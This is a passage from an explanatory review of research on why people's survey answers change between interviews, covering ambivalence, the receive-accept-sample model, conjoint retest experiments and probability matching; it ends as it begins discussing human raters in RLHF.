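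Averaging answers over more questions raises the correlation between interviews even when most people have no opinion and answer at random. Suppose 30 per cent of people hold fixed views and take the same side on every economic question, half of them on the left and half on the right, while the other 70 per cent toss a coin for each answer. As the number of questions grows, the coin-tossers' averages move toward the middle, so more of the remaining variation comes from people with fixed views. The correlation is 0.30 for one question, 0.63 for four and 0.91 for 25.

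### Whose answers does averaging steady?

Among the coin-tossers in that example, people's averages in one interview are unrelated to their averages in the next, however many questions they answer. If everyone instead had a stable leaning and the questions were merely noisy, averaging over more questions should make everyone's averages more consistent between interviews.

In the 1972–76 panel, Freeder and colleagues found that using four economic questions instead of one raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.61. But the gain depended on whether people knew where the candidates or parties stood. Across the panels with four-question scales, extra questions clearly helped people who placed them correctly on most or all issues, but did little for those who placed them wrongly on every issue. In 1972–76, the correlation was 0.88 for people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues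 and 0.36 for those who placed them wrongly on all four, though the first group was only 8 per cent of the panel. The averages for the six panels with such scales, three of which overlap, were similar, at 0.82 and 0.34.

They also compared single questions with the 25-question scale, grouping people by their scores on a test of general political knowledge. Among the least knowledgeable fifth, the correlation between interviews rose from 0.22 for one question to 0.52 for all 25. Among the most knowledgeable fifth, it rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The least knowledgeable people were therefore not all answering at random, but even on the 25-question scale their scores were far less stable than those of the most knowledgeable.

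These results do not fully rule out hidden stable opinions, because averaging also removes views that are specific to one question. Suppose a man firmly favours higher taxes on the rich and firmly opposes government health insurance. When his answers are averaged, the two views cancel out and he looks like a moderate. Freeder and colleagues note that less knowledgeable people often combine strong positions from both sides. If a group's stable views were unrelated from one question to the next, averaging would shrink the views and the noise by the same proportion, so the correlation would not rise.

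Their results for single questions avoid this problem. On all 38 issues they examined, people who placed the candidates or parties correctly gave more stable answers than people who did not. The same person was also about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue where they had placed the candidates or parties correctly than on an issue where they had not. Age, general attentiveness and other fixed traits cannot explain this difference, because they do not vary from issue to issue.

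Freeder and colleagues estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on many issues. They started with the share of people at levels of knowledge where the correlation reached about 0.70, which was between 25 and 50 per cent depending on the panel. They then reduced the estimate because only 70 to 80 per cent of people who knew the positions also agreed with their own party, and those who disagreed usually had unstable views. The result gives a sense of scale but is not a count of individuals, because a correlation describes a group, and even a group with a correlation of 0.55 will include some people whose views never change. The cut-off of 0.70 is also a matter of judgement.

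### Are stable people repeating their party's line?

If stable answers come mainly from people who know and share their party's position, those people may be repeating it. Freeder and colleagues think much of the stability probably comes from people following their party, though they accept that others choose a party because of an issue they already care about.

Their main evidence is the difference between people who agreed with their party and people who did not. On most issues, people who knew the parties' positions but rejected their own party's gave very unstable answers, which would not be expected if knowledge alone made opinions steady. When the researchers counted people as knowledgeable only if they also agreed with a party or candidate they stuck with, the estimated effect of knowledge on staying on one side of an issue doubled.

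Part of this difference would appear even if nobody followed a party or changed their mind, because an answer that goes against a person's party is more likely to be a mistake and so less likely to recur. Suppose 80 per cent of a party's supporters really agree with its position, and everyone misreports their view 10 per cent of the time. In the first interview, 26 per cent will appear to disagree with the party, but nearly a third of them will really agree with it. In the second interview, only 65 per cent of those who appeared to disagree will give the same answer, compared with 88 per cent of those who appeared to agree.

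However, people who disagreed with their party on abortion, marijuana, women's rights or busing to desegregate schools often held steady views. On these issues, at least, many people had opinions they had not taken from their party.

Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, found much more stability of this kind. They reanalysed a survey in which 513 Americans answered questions about 13 policies in January 2014 and again in late February. They divided the variation in answers into ideology, idiosyncrasy and instability. Ideology is the part that a person's position on a single left-right line can predict. Idiosyncrasy is the part that this line cannot predict but that reflects a view on one issue the person repeats in the second interview. Instability is everything that changes between interviews, whatever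 the cause.

On average, ideology accounted for 14 per cent of the variation, idiosyncrasy for 42 per cent and instability for 45 per cent. Only about a quarter of the stable variation followed a left-right line. If most stable answers merely repeated a party's whole programme, that share should have been much higher, as it was among politicians. On the issues put to both groups, ideology accounted for 55 per cent of the variation among state legislators and 15 per cent among citizens.

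Ideology mattered most for Medicare, taxes, social security and health care, which concern the size of government, and Freeder and colleagues built most of their scales from economic questions like these. Views on immigration and marijuana were among the most stable, but a person's other opinions barely helped predict them. Party loyalty may therefore explain a good deal of the stability on economic policy and much less on other issues. However, the interviews were only about six weeks apart, so some of the idiosyncratic views may not have lasted for years, and some people may have remembered their earlier answers.

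The same three-way division can explain why averaging helped only modestly in the 1972–76 panel. Starting from a correlation of 0.43 for one question, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.75 for four, well above the 0.61 that Freeder and colleagues found. Suppose instead that 15 per cent of the variance in each answer comes from a general leaning, 28 per cent from stable views specific to that question, and 57 per cent from noise. The correlation for *k* questions is then:

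(0.15 + 0.28/*k*) / (0.15 + 0.28/*k* + 0.57/*k*)

This gives 0.43, 0.50, 0.56 and 0.61 for one to four questions, the averages Freeder and colleagues reported. Other divisions, including some with real changes of opinion, could fit about as well. But if this one is roughly right, the general leaning makes up about a third of what is stable in a single answer and two-thirds of what is stable in the four-question average. An AI aggregator that reduced each person's answers to a left-right score would have a steadier measure but would lose most of what that person consistently thinks about particular policies.

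## Considerations and the receive-accept-sample model

Panel studies record people's answers but not the thoughts behind them. Jennifer Hochschild's long interviews, published in 1981, recorded both. Her interviewees readily answered fixed-choice questions, but when they could talk freely, she wrote, they would "shade, modulate, deny, retract, or just grind to a halt in frustration". Many contradicted themselves within a single conversation. Hochschild attributed this to ambivalence like Vincent Sartori's.

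Her sample was small and not representative, and pressing people to think hard about their views may have created some of the conflict. Zaller and Feldman thought the basic insight was right, and built a theory of survey answers on three axioms:

- Ambivalence: most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues.
- Response: people answer a question by averaging the considerations that are salient to them at that moment.
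- Accessibility: chance partly decides which considerations are salient, and those that people have thought about recently are more likely to come to mind.

Someone who rarely thinks about an issue and has to answer quickly may have only one consideration to average, so their answer follows whatever thought came first.

### From mixed thoughts to changed answers

Suppose that 60 per cent of a woman's considerations favour a policy and 40 per cent count against it. If she answers from one consideration drawn at random, she says "yes" 60 per cent of the time. If she draws three and goes with the majority, she says "yes" when all three are favourable or exactly two are:

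0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The chance that she gives different answers in two interviews is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 48 per cent if she samples one consideration and 45.6 per cent if she samples three. The table compares her with a man whose considerations are 80 per cent favourable. Its figures hold if all considerations count equally and each draw is independent of the others.

| Considerations sampled | Woman (60% favourable) says "yes" | Woman reverses | Man (80% favourable) says "yes" | Man reverses |
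|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 45.6% | 89.6% | 18.6% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 43.3% | 94.2% | 10.9% |

Thinking of more considerations makes the man's answers much more stable but barely affects the woman's. She would need to sample about 60 considerations to reduce her reversals to 10 per cent. For people whose considerations are nearly evenly balanced, the instability comes from that balance, and a little more thought will not remove it.

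The draws may not be independent in practice. If both interviews ask the same question just before the opinion item, as in Jenke and King's 2026 test, the same ideas may come to mind each time.

Repeated answers alone can't confirm this theory. In the earlier worked example of measurement error, everyone had a fixed view and reported it correctly 77.4 per cent of the time. People with 77.4 per cent of their considerations on one side, who drew one at each interview, would produce the same data. Similarly, if someone says "yes" 68 per cent of the time, an AI aggregator given only her answers could not determine whether 68 per cent of her considerations are favourable and she uses one, or 60 per cent are favourable and she uses five. Researchers need evidence about the considerations themselves to separate these possibilities.

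### The 1987 pilot study

Zaller and Feldman collected such evidence through the National Election Studies, a long-running American academic survey. Interviewers telephoned 457 people in May 1987 and 360 in June. They asked whether the government should guarantee everyone a job and a good standard of living, whether it should provide more or fewer services, and whether it should make a special effort to help Black Americans.

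For a randomly chosen half of the sample, interviewers took the answer to each question and immediately asked what had gone through the person's mind. For the other half, they read the question, asked what came to mind about its main phrases, such as "letting each person get ahead on their own", then read the question again and took the answer. Zaller and Feldman called the questions asked before the answer stop-and-think probes. Coders noted which side, if any, each remark favoured. About three-quarters of the remarks had a clear direction, though the coders disagreed in 10 to 15 per cent of cases.

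Zaller and Feldman counted people as conflicted if, over the two interviews, they gave reasons on both sides, said they were torn, or made a single remark that recognised both sides. Depending on the issue, 36 to 48 per cent of those who explained their answers afterwards were conflicted, as were about 75 per cent of those who stopped to think before answering.

The lower range is probably an underestimate, because people explaining an answer they have just given mostly mention what supports it. The higher figure may be too high, because in the stop-and-think probes interviewers asked about each side in turn, which invited a reason for each. Zaller and Feldman (1987) admitted in an early report on the pilot, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, that they could not distinguish people who were deeply torn from people who "glibly mention several different ideas" because an interviewer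 had invited them to talk. The pilot is good evidence that most people can think of something to say for both sides, but weaker evidence that both sides matter to them.

The balance of people's remarks correlated with their answers, on average at about 0.40 for remarks made before answering and about 0.70 for remarks made afterwards. Zaller and Feldman attributed much of the difference to coding errors, which were more common for remarks made before answering, but some of it could come from people justifying the answer they had just given.

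One teacher strongly favoured more government services in May, because schools were in crisis and desperately needed money. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Neither interview on its own showed any sign of conflict. Another woman had mixed feelings in both interviews, for much the same reasons, but took a different side each time. A man opposed guaranteed jobs both times, but his thinking changed. In the first interview he worried about the needy, and in the second he gave six reasons, all on the conservative side.

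Zaller and Feldman also scored each person's remarks from 0 (evenly split) to 1 (all favouring one side). Among people who explained their answers afterwards, 50 to 59 per cent of those who scored 0 gave the same answer in both interviews, compared with 87 to 96 per cent of those who scored 1. The evenly split groups had only 7 to 11 people each.

A larger problem with this result is that the score combined remarks from both interviews, so anyone who changed their answer and then justified the new one would automatically look ambivalent. Scores from a single interview avoid this problem, but they barely predicted who would change. Zaller and Feldman concluded that most of the conflict lies between interviews, as it did for the teacher. That is reasonable, but it is also reasonable to think that people change their answers for some other reason and then find arguments to match. The stop-and-think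 half is a fairer test because those remarks came before the answers. The pattern there was weaker but still present. Between 54 and 63 per cent of people whose remarks were evenly split repeated their answer, compared with 73 to 88 per cent of those whose remarks were one-sided.

The pilot also gave only limited support to the idea that people average their considerations. If they do, the balance of their thoughts in one interview should help predict their answer in the other, even after allowing for which side they took the first time. Someone with five reasons in favour and none against should be more likely to repeat their answer than someone with three in favour and two against. Among people who explained their answers afterwards, the balance added little predictive power in five of six tests. The drawbacks they mentioned for their chosen option barely predicted their next answer. In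 1987 Zaller and Feldman therefore leaned towards a simpler account, in which one dominant consideration determines the answer, though they called the evidence inconclusive. The 1992 axioms allow for either account.

### Does stopping to think help?

People who stopped to think before answering did not give more consistent answers than people who explained their answers afterwards. Zaller and Feldman had expected that they would, based on the idea that unstable answers come from hasty searches of memory. Averaged over the three issues, the correlation between May and June answers among the least politically aware people was 0.47 for those who stopped to think and 0.68 for those who explained their answers afterwards. Among the most aware, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.67, respectively.

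The comparison is unfair because, by an accident of design, interviewers offered an explicit "no interest" option only to the half who answered first. In that half, 38 per cent of the less aware respondents gave no opinion, compared with 4 per cent in the stop-and-think half. Many of the people with the least to say had therefore dropped out of the first group but not the second, which would make the first group look steadier.

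Another reason for caution is that the test was too small to detect a benefit of the size implied by the worked example. If stopping to think raised the number of considerations from one to three, the woman's chance of reversing would fall by less than three percentage points, and most of the groups being compared had only 30 to 60 members. But the small group sizes can't explain why the correlations fell so far among the less aware.

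One result did favour extra thought, but only among the more aware. Their general views on social welfare predicted their answers about twice as strongly if they had stopped to think first. The uneven "no interest" option should have worked against this result, which makes it more credible. To explain why the less aware did not gain, Zaller and Feldman tentatively cited experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson, in which giving reasons made people's stated attitudes less reliable, especially when they knew little about the subject. Reasons that are easy to put into words may displace feelings, and less aware people may rely more on feelings. If so, asking everyone to explain themselves before recording their preferences would make some of those preferences less reliable.

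### Where considerations come from

Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) added an account of how people acquire considerations. They receive messages from politicians, journalists and other prominent sources, accept some of them, and later sample from what they have accepted. The full model keeps the response and accessibility axioms and adds two others. Under the reception axiom, the more closely people follow an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand messages about it. Under the resistance axiom, people reject messages that conflict with their values or party loyalties, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. In *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion* (1992), the chapter that sets out the model, Zaller conceded that the model is not a fully accurate account of how people think, but he wanted one simple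 enough to test on ordinary survey data.

The first half of the model reduces to a product:

chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

Political awareness, which researchers usually measure with factual questions about politics, affects the two chances in opposite ways. People who ignore politics would accept almost anything but hear very little. People who follow it closely hear nearly everything but can recognise and reject what comes from the other side. Those in the middle hear a fair amount and lack some of the knowledge they would need to resist it, so they may change the most. These invented figures show the effect:

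| Message | Low awareness | Middle awareness | High awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, from the other side | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |
| Loud, from the other side | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% | 1.0 × 0.2 = 20% |
| Quiet, from their own side | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% | 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |

The moderately aware change most only in the first row. A heavily publicized message reaches nearly everyone, so the least aware, who resist least, change most. If the message comes from people's own side, they have no reason to resist it, so change rises with awareness.

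A person can accept a message without switching sides. In a later chapter, *Basic processes of "attitude change"* (1992), Zaller wrote that attitudes in the usual sense do not exist in his model, so a change of attitude is a change in the balance of considerations. Suppose a man has four considerations in favour of a policy and six against, and accepts two new ones in favour. If he answers a survey question from a single consideration drawn at random, his chance of saying "yes" rises from 40 to 50 per cent. He might give the same answer as before or a different one, and neither would show how much the balance had changed.

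### Could any result refute it?

If loudness and resistance are free to vary, the formula can produce change that rises with awareness, falls with it, or peaks in the middle. Unless researchers measure loudness and resistance independently, they can explain almost any pattern after the fact. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a reassessment of his book after 20 years, Zaller (2012) accepted that a model that fits many patterns may explain little, but argued that his model makes riskier predictions when messages change over time.

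*Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller 1991) extends the model to two opposing flows of messages, using the Vietnam War as its main example. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed American liberals became more supportive of the war, while highly informed liberals turned against it. The model can explain this if a prominent pro-war message reached both groups but a less prominent anti-war message reached mainly the well informed. The initial rise in support among moderately informed liberals would be hard to explain if liberals had just been working out what their values implied.

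Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, found less support for the model in Canada's 1988 election, which parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. Interviewers spoke to about 80 people on each of the campaign's 47 days. As Zaller would expect, 65 per cent of people in the top third for awareness knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, against 30 per cent in the bottom third. But among those who knew, the more aware were no better at matching their opinion of the agreement to their values and party loyalties. Over the campaign, estimated support among people predisposed against free trade fell by 66 percentage points for the least aware and 55 points for the most aware.

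Dobrzynska and Blais anticipated the defence that the campaign was so intense that awareness hardly mattered. They thought the agreement was technical and unfamiliar enough for awareness to matter, but noted that the theory gives no clear way to decide whether it did, which makes the theory easy to defend against contrary results. Their result is therefore strong evidence against the resistance axiom only if one accepts their description of the campaign.

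Experiments raise a similar doubt about resistance. In 20 survey experiments, Coppock (2016) found that people moved a little in the direction of the information they received, whatever their starting position, and that in most cases the change lasted at least ten days. Resistance could still occur outside such experiments, where messages often come with a party label that people can use to decide whether to reject them.

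### Reasons that people forget

Another objection is that people may not build their opinions from memory. The psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park argued in 1986 that people often judge things as they learn about them. They update a running tally with each new piece of information and store the result, and can then forget the information. A voter who hears two good things about a candidate and one bad thing might remember only that she likes him. When asked why, she could struggle to give a reason, or recall only the bad thing, though her liking is real and may last for years.

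Lodge (1995) applied this criticism to political science, where the standard models assumed that citizens draw on remembered political information to answer surveys and to vote. If people keep tallies instead, the thoughts they list in an interview are a poor guide to their attitudes, and someone who can't offer any reasons may still have a settled attitude.

In the pilot, the thoughts people listed matched their answers. This counts somewhat against running tallies on policy, which don't require such a match. Zaller and Feldman did not regard the match as decisive, because a person could recall a stored verdict and then think of reasons that fit it. They agreed that some tallying must occur, but pointed out that even its strongest advocates had so far found it only in judgements of people, not of policies. This seems plausible, because voters hear about a president all the time and can easily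 keep a running judgement of one person, but few would keep one on the proper level of government services before being asked about it in a survey. People might still keep a tally on an issue they follow closely. Running tallies therefore explain steady ratings of famous politicians better than they explain unstable answers about policy.

### Belief sampling

The survey psychologists Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski proposed in 1988 that people answer an attitude question in four steps: they decide what it is about, search their memory for relevant thoughts, combine these into a judgement, and fit that judgement to the available answers. In *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Rasinski developed this into the belief-sampling model. As in Zaller's account, people sample from what they hold in memory and average the results. Two answers should agree more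 often when the two samples overlap, or when everything in memory points the same way.

The belief-sampling model differs from Zaller's mainly in what people can retrieve. In belief sampling, people can retrieve ready-made evaluations and general values as well as particular reasons, so a person with a settled view can simply report it. The model is therefore compatible with running tallies, and it fits laboratory research in which people construct some preferences on the spot but not others. Zaller's model explains more about politics because it covers how considerations reach people and why attentive partisans end up with mostly one-sided considerations.

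A 1989 experiment by Tourangeau, Rasinski and colleagues supports what the two models have in common. Earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it very important, but did not affect other people's answers. People with conflicting considerations could therefore be influenced even on issues they thought very important.

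Separating the four steps also helps explain why the teacher's answer changed. Zaller and Feldman suspected that such changes happen mainly at the first step, when people decide what the question is about. The teacher took it to be about schools in May and about the size of government in June. That suspicion brings their theory closer to Achen's view that vague questions cause instability, as they acknowledged in 1987. The teacher may have had two stable attitudes, one for school spending and one against big government, and separate questions might have recovered both. But if the teacher had never weighed one against the other, no rewording would reveal a stable opinion on the total level of services.

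### What Zaller later thought he had left out

In his 2012 reassessment, Zaller defended the core of the model but said the book had overstated the importance of the opinions it explains. These opinions are the issue positions people state in surveys after taking cues from political leaders. He was impressed by Gabriel Lenz's finding that voters adopt their party's positions but give them little weight when they vote.

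Zaller also reinterpreted some of his own evidence. In 1971 President Nixon announced controls on wages and prices, a policy at odds with Republican principles. Support for price controls among Republican activists rose from 37 per cent before the speech to 82 per cent after it. In 1992 Zaller used this case to show how powerfully leaders shape opinion. Twenty years later he thought it showed how weak the activists' opinions on price controls had been, since those opinions changed while their loyalty to Nixon lasted.

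Zaller still attributed much of the instability among less informed people to ambivalence, but ambivalence can't account for everyone. A survey put the question about government services to roughly 1,350 Americans in 1990 and again in 1992, offering a seven-point scale and the option of saying they hadn't thought much about it. Only 22 per cent chose the same point both times, while 32 per cent moved but stayed on the same side or near the middle, and 17 per cent switched sides. Another 28 per cent had no opinion in at least one of the interviews. Some of these people may have been torn, but many had probably given the matter little thought, which is closer to Converse's idea of nonattitudes.

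The book had also neglected what the political scientist V. O. Key called latent opinions, which surveys miss because nothing has yet brought them out. In 1963 President Kennedy privately doubted that the United States could stay in Vietnam, but believed that voters would not re-elect him if he let the country fall to communism. Polls at the time showed no such deep commitment to Vietnam. Kennedy was guessing how people would react after a defeat, with Republicans blaming him for it. Zaller thought Kennedy might well have been right, but the polls of 1963 could not have shown whether he was, because the considerations that would have decided people's answers were not yet on their minds.

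## The same question asked twice within one study

Repeating a question a few minutes later in the same survey meets two of Jenke and King's three conditions for a clean test. Hardly anyone's circumstances change in that time, and almost nobody drops out. Memory is the remaining problem, because people who recognise the question may repeat their answer just to be consistent.

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, got around this by using questions that are hard to remember. In a conjoint experiment, people read a table describing two invented options, whose features the researchers pick at random, and choose one. Jenke and King give an example with 13 rows about two candidates for Congress. One is a divorced Hispanic Republican who opposes abortion but would give undocumented immigrants citizenship or guest worker status.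 The other is a married Asian American Democrat who supports abortion rights but would give undocumented immigrants neither. After choosing a candidate, people make the same kind of choice for several other invented pairs, which serve as distractors. They then see the first pair again, usually with the columns swapped.

None of the 9,472 people in Clayton and colleagues' surveys mentioned seeing the same pair twice, even when they were asked an open question about why they made their choice. Some may have noticed and not said so. Jenke and King's *Supplementary Appendix* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which 106 people said whether they had seen the pair before. Those who claimed to remember it were no better at recalling which candidate they had chosen than those who did not. The sample was small, but anyone who did remember their first answer would probably repeat it, which would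 make people's answers look steadier than they are.

### How many people reversed

Clayton and colleagues reran eight published conjoint studies, on subjects such as housing developments, climate agreements and immigrants. They assigned each of 3,289 people to two of the studies. In each study, people made five choices and then faced the first one again. On average, 77 per cent chose the same option both times, with individual studies ranging from 73 to 81 per cent. These results exclude people who failed an attention check at the start.

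Jenke and King used versions of the same design in 53 surveys over three years and found that, on average, 23.0 per cent of people reversed their choice. This is close to the earlier result, but the two projects are not fully independent because Gary King worked on both.

Swapping the columns could inflate these figures, because someone who always picks the left-hand candidate will seem to change their answer every time. Clayton and colleagues checked this by leaving the columns in place for some people, and found only a small difference.

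Jenke and King also compare their result with a 1948 panel study in Elmira, New York, which asked people about their vote twice, a month apart. Allowing for dropouts, between 11 and 33 per cent changed their answer. The midpoint is 22 per cent, and Jenke and King conclude that instability has not changed in 75 years. The comparison is weak because the range is wide and a vote in a real presidential election is very different from a choice between invented candidates.

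### Two readings of 23 per cent

Clayton and colleagues assume that everyone has a fixed preference between the two options and sometimes reports the wrong one. Jenke and King think that the choice itself is partly random. On both accounts, the chance of a reversal is 2*p*(1 − *p*), as in the earlier examples.

Suppose that everyone is equally steady. Setting the formula to 0.23 and solving for *p* gives:

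*p* = (1 + √(1 − 2 × 0.23))/2 = 0.87

If 23 per cent of people reverse their answer, each person could be giving their usual answer 87 per cent of the time. Clayton and colleagues would call the other 13 per cent of answers errors, while Jenke and King would attribute many of them to intrinsic stochasticity.

Converse's black-and-white model fits just as well. If 46 per cent of people choose between the two answers at random, with equal probability, and the other 54 per cent always give the same answer, half of the first group will change their answer, which again gives 23 per cent. As with the Michigan panel, researchers would have to ask the question a fourth time to distinguish these possibilities. An online survey of a few thousand people could then detect the difference, provided they did not notice the repeats.

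Evidence about who reverses suggests that neither extreme is right. Jenke and King found that roughly 50 per cent of people who spent about two seconds on the choice reversed it. The rate fell quickly as people took longer, then levelled off at 22 per cent after about ten seconds. The extra time itself caused at least part of the drop. When they set time limits at random, about 50 per cent of those allowed two seconds reversed, compared with 26 per cent of those allowed six.

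Nobody can read a long table in two seconds, so people who answer that fast are choosing more or less at random. But haste doesn't explain all the reversals, since more than a fifth of those who took plenty of time also reversed their answers.

Distraction has a similar, partial effect. Of the people who said they were not at all preoccupied when they started the survey, 21 per cent reversed, and the rate was 13 percentage points higher among those who said they were very preoccupied. People who said their minds had wandered during the question were about 10 points more likely to reverse than those who did not. The oldest people reported less preoccupation and mind-wandering than the youngest, and they reversed less often. These results suggest that most of the instability would remain without distraction, although people can misjudge their own attention.

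### Better wording and repeated cues

Jenke and King argue that bad wording is not the main cause either. A loaded question usually pushes both answers in the same direction. Adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion, for example, might make more people oppose abortion both times without making anyone less consistent.

They also tested improved wording directly in four experiments, giving some people older questions from the American National Election Studies and others a clearer version. The questions covered defence spending, government services, medical insurance and how often people discuss politics. The clearer version slightly increased instability on two questions and reduced it by slightly more on the other two, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

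These tests were too small to show that wording hardly matters. Each survey had between 106 and 120 people, so each group had about 50 to 60 if the two were equal in size. With groups of that size, a test would miss a fall in instability from 25 to 12.5 per cent more than half the time.

Jenke and King also found that how often people change their answers depends heavily on the question. In a separate survey of 3,521 people, each person answered one of ten questions twice, and the questions ranged from easy to hard. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender. On a question that asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale between tougher environmental regulation and less of a burden on business, 53 per cent changed their answer. That figure is not directly comparable with 23 per cent on a two-option question, because moving from 3 to 4 counts as a change, and people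 who picked points at random would change 86 per cent of the time. In general, though, the longer a question took to answer, the less stable the answers were.

Jenke and King attribute this pattern to intrinsic stochasticity because, they argue, harder thinking involves more randomness. Achen could have used the same pattern as evidence that the questions were at fault. If the same person would answer a simpler question more consistently, it is hard to attribute the instability to the person alone. Jenke and King themselves advise researchers to write simpler questions.

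Researchers tested Zaller and Feldman's theory by showing people the same material just before each time they asked the question, so that the same considerations would come to mind. In the largest experiment, with 1,037 people, the material was about young leaders, morally upstanding leaders, diversity in politics, or the shortage of women in office. None of these made people's choices noticeably more stable than those of people who saw no such material.

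This counts against the idea that changes of context cause most of the reversals, but there are two reasons to be cautious. First, the material had inconsistent effects, as the passage about young leaders shifted the first choice by 11 percentage points but hardly affected the second, while the passage about women had a clear effect only on the second. Second, people in the comparison group also made both choices within minutes, in almost the same setting, so there was little change of context for the repeated material to remove. Considerations could still come to mind by chance when the context stays the same.

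An eye-tracking study makes that possibility more plausible. Jenke and King used webcams to follow the gaze of 609 people as they read the candidate table on both occasions. People whose gaze paths differed more between the two readings were more likely to reverse their choice. The researchers measured the equipment's error by running the same video of a face through the software twice, and estimated that at least 60 per cent of the difference between paths came from the people rather than the equipment.

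Jenke and King treat these changes in gaze as a source of intrinsic randomness, but we would also expect them if people sample considerations. In the example above, a liberal who reads the abortion row might pick the Democrat, then notice the immigration row on the repeat and pick the Republican. The study measured the overall distance between the two gaze paths, so it does not show whether people reversed their choices because they noticed different rows.

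### Telling people the odds

Jenke and King's most direct evidence for random choice comes from experiments that try to remove any uncertainty about which option is better. In one, 215 people voted for candidates for four offices, told only that Candidate A in each race had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country. Voting for A every time gave the best chance of a good result, but 45 per cent did not follow a consistent rule. Across eight such experiments, the share who mixed their choices ranged from 45 to 66 per cent and averaged 50.5 per cent.

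The experiments pit two explanations of unstable choice against each other. In the random utility model, which economists often use, people pick the option that seems better, but a passing error affects how good each one seems. If *π* is the person's belief that A is better, expressed as a probability, and *η* is the error, they choose A when:

*π* + *η* > 0.5

People who are told the odds should make few errors and nearly always choose A. Under probability matching, people choose A in proportion to how likely they think it is to be better, so knowing the odds does not make them consistent. With odds of 70 per cent, always picking the favourite is right 70 per cent of the time, but matching is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Even so, Jenke and King cite decades of experiments that found matching in people and in other animals, including pigeons and bees.

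If everyone in the first experiment had matched, 68 per cent would have mixed their four votes (1 − 0.75⁴ − 0.25⁴). The observed 45 per cent is consistent with about two-thirds of people matching and the rest always voting for A. It is equally consistent with about half tossing a coin for each vote and the rest always voting for A, since 87.5 per cent of coin-tossers would mix their votes. The result therefore shows that many people do not always pick the more likely winner, but it does not show that they match.

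Some people who mixed their votes may have been hedging rather than choosing by chance. If they thought the same Candidate A was running for all four offices, giving one vote to B would guarantee at least one good result. A person could plan this and do it again if asked the next day. In two of the experiments, Jenke and King checked that people understood the odds and reminded them before each vote. Many people still mixed their votes, so confusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but reminders would not stop anyone from hedging.

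The appendix shows that the eight experiments also differed more than their average suggests. One stated no odds and instead let people divide ten votes between two candidates from an ordinary conjoint table. Someone who splits the votes seven to three may just be expressing a mild preference.

Another experiment gave odds of nine in ten and asked for two choices, with several other questions in between. Separating the choices makes hedging less likely, but the favourite candidate also changed between them. Probability matching predicts that 18 per cent of people would pick the favourite exactly once (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), but at least 45 per cent were inconsistent in this way. Some people probably missed the change and picked the same letter twice, which would count as inconsistent even though they had not chosen at random.

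### From invented candidates to policy opinions

The candidates in a conjoint experiment are invented, so every respondent has to construct a choice on the spot from their views on parties, policies and personal qualities. These experiments therefore can't test Converse's claim that many people have no attitude on real issues. Jenke and King reject that claim because a large body of research has found meaningful opinions and because people are hard to persuade to change them. They also rely on Achen's and Erikson's models, but the Michigan data those models explain are also consistent with many people having no attitude.

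Clayton and colleagues asked the same people both kinds of question, about a week apart, to compare them. Their results appear below with those of Jenke and King.

| Question | Time between askings | Gave a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Own gender | Minutes | Almost nobody |
| Party, size of government and affirmative action (three questions) | About a week | 3–13% |
| Invented candidates | About a week | 20.5% |
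| Invented candidates and similar choices | Minutes | 23% |
| Environmental regulation, on a seven-point scale | Minutes | 53% |

People answered these three ordinary questions much more consistently than they chose between the invented candidates. Some may have remembered their earlier answers, since a question about party is easier to remember than a table of 13 features. But the 23 per cent rate describes a particular kind of difficult choice, not political opinions in general. The rate for a policy question could be much lower or much higher.

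The table also suggests that choices between candidates were no less stable after a week than after a few minutes, though the comparison is rough because the samples differed. Converse similarly found that people's answers were about as stable over four years as over two, so most of the instability seems to be present from the start.

Jenke and King considered whether people reverse their choices because they are nearly indifferent between the candidates. Reversals became more common as the two candidates became more alike, but about 20 per cent of people reversed even when the candidates differed on all six features in the table. Jenke and King infer that near-indifference cannot be the only cause. But more differences do not always make the choice easier, and they can make it harder if one candidate has the better policies and the other the better character.

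Jenke and King grant that they can't tell from their evidence where the variation comes from. They call lasting dispositions and judgements that people form when needed, including averages of considerations, "observationally equivalent", and count both as possible contributors to intrinsic stochasticity. Oprea and Woodford (2026), in *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, review the related idea that choices vary because the brain handles information imprecisely. "Intrinsic stochasticity" thus covers several processes, including the construction of opinions that Zaller and Feldman described.

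The experiments do show that people can reverse a choice within minutes, without any change in their circumstances, and often after reading the question carefully. An AI aggregator that treated each choice as a fixed preference would overstate how much the choices reveal about these people. Jenke and King recommend that researchers ask their most important question twice in the same survey, which would also let an aggregator estimate how unstable the answers are. Estimating this for each person would require much more data. The respondents that Jenke and King simulated with a language model would be a poor substitute for real ones, because their answers were much too stable.

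### People who rate AI outputs

Language model developers already collect human judgements on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's answers, and the developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

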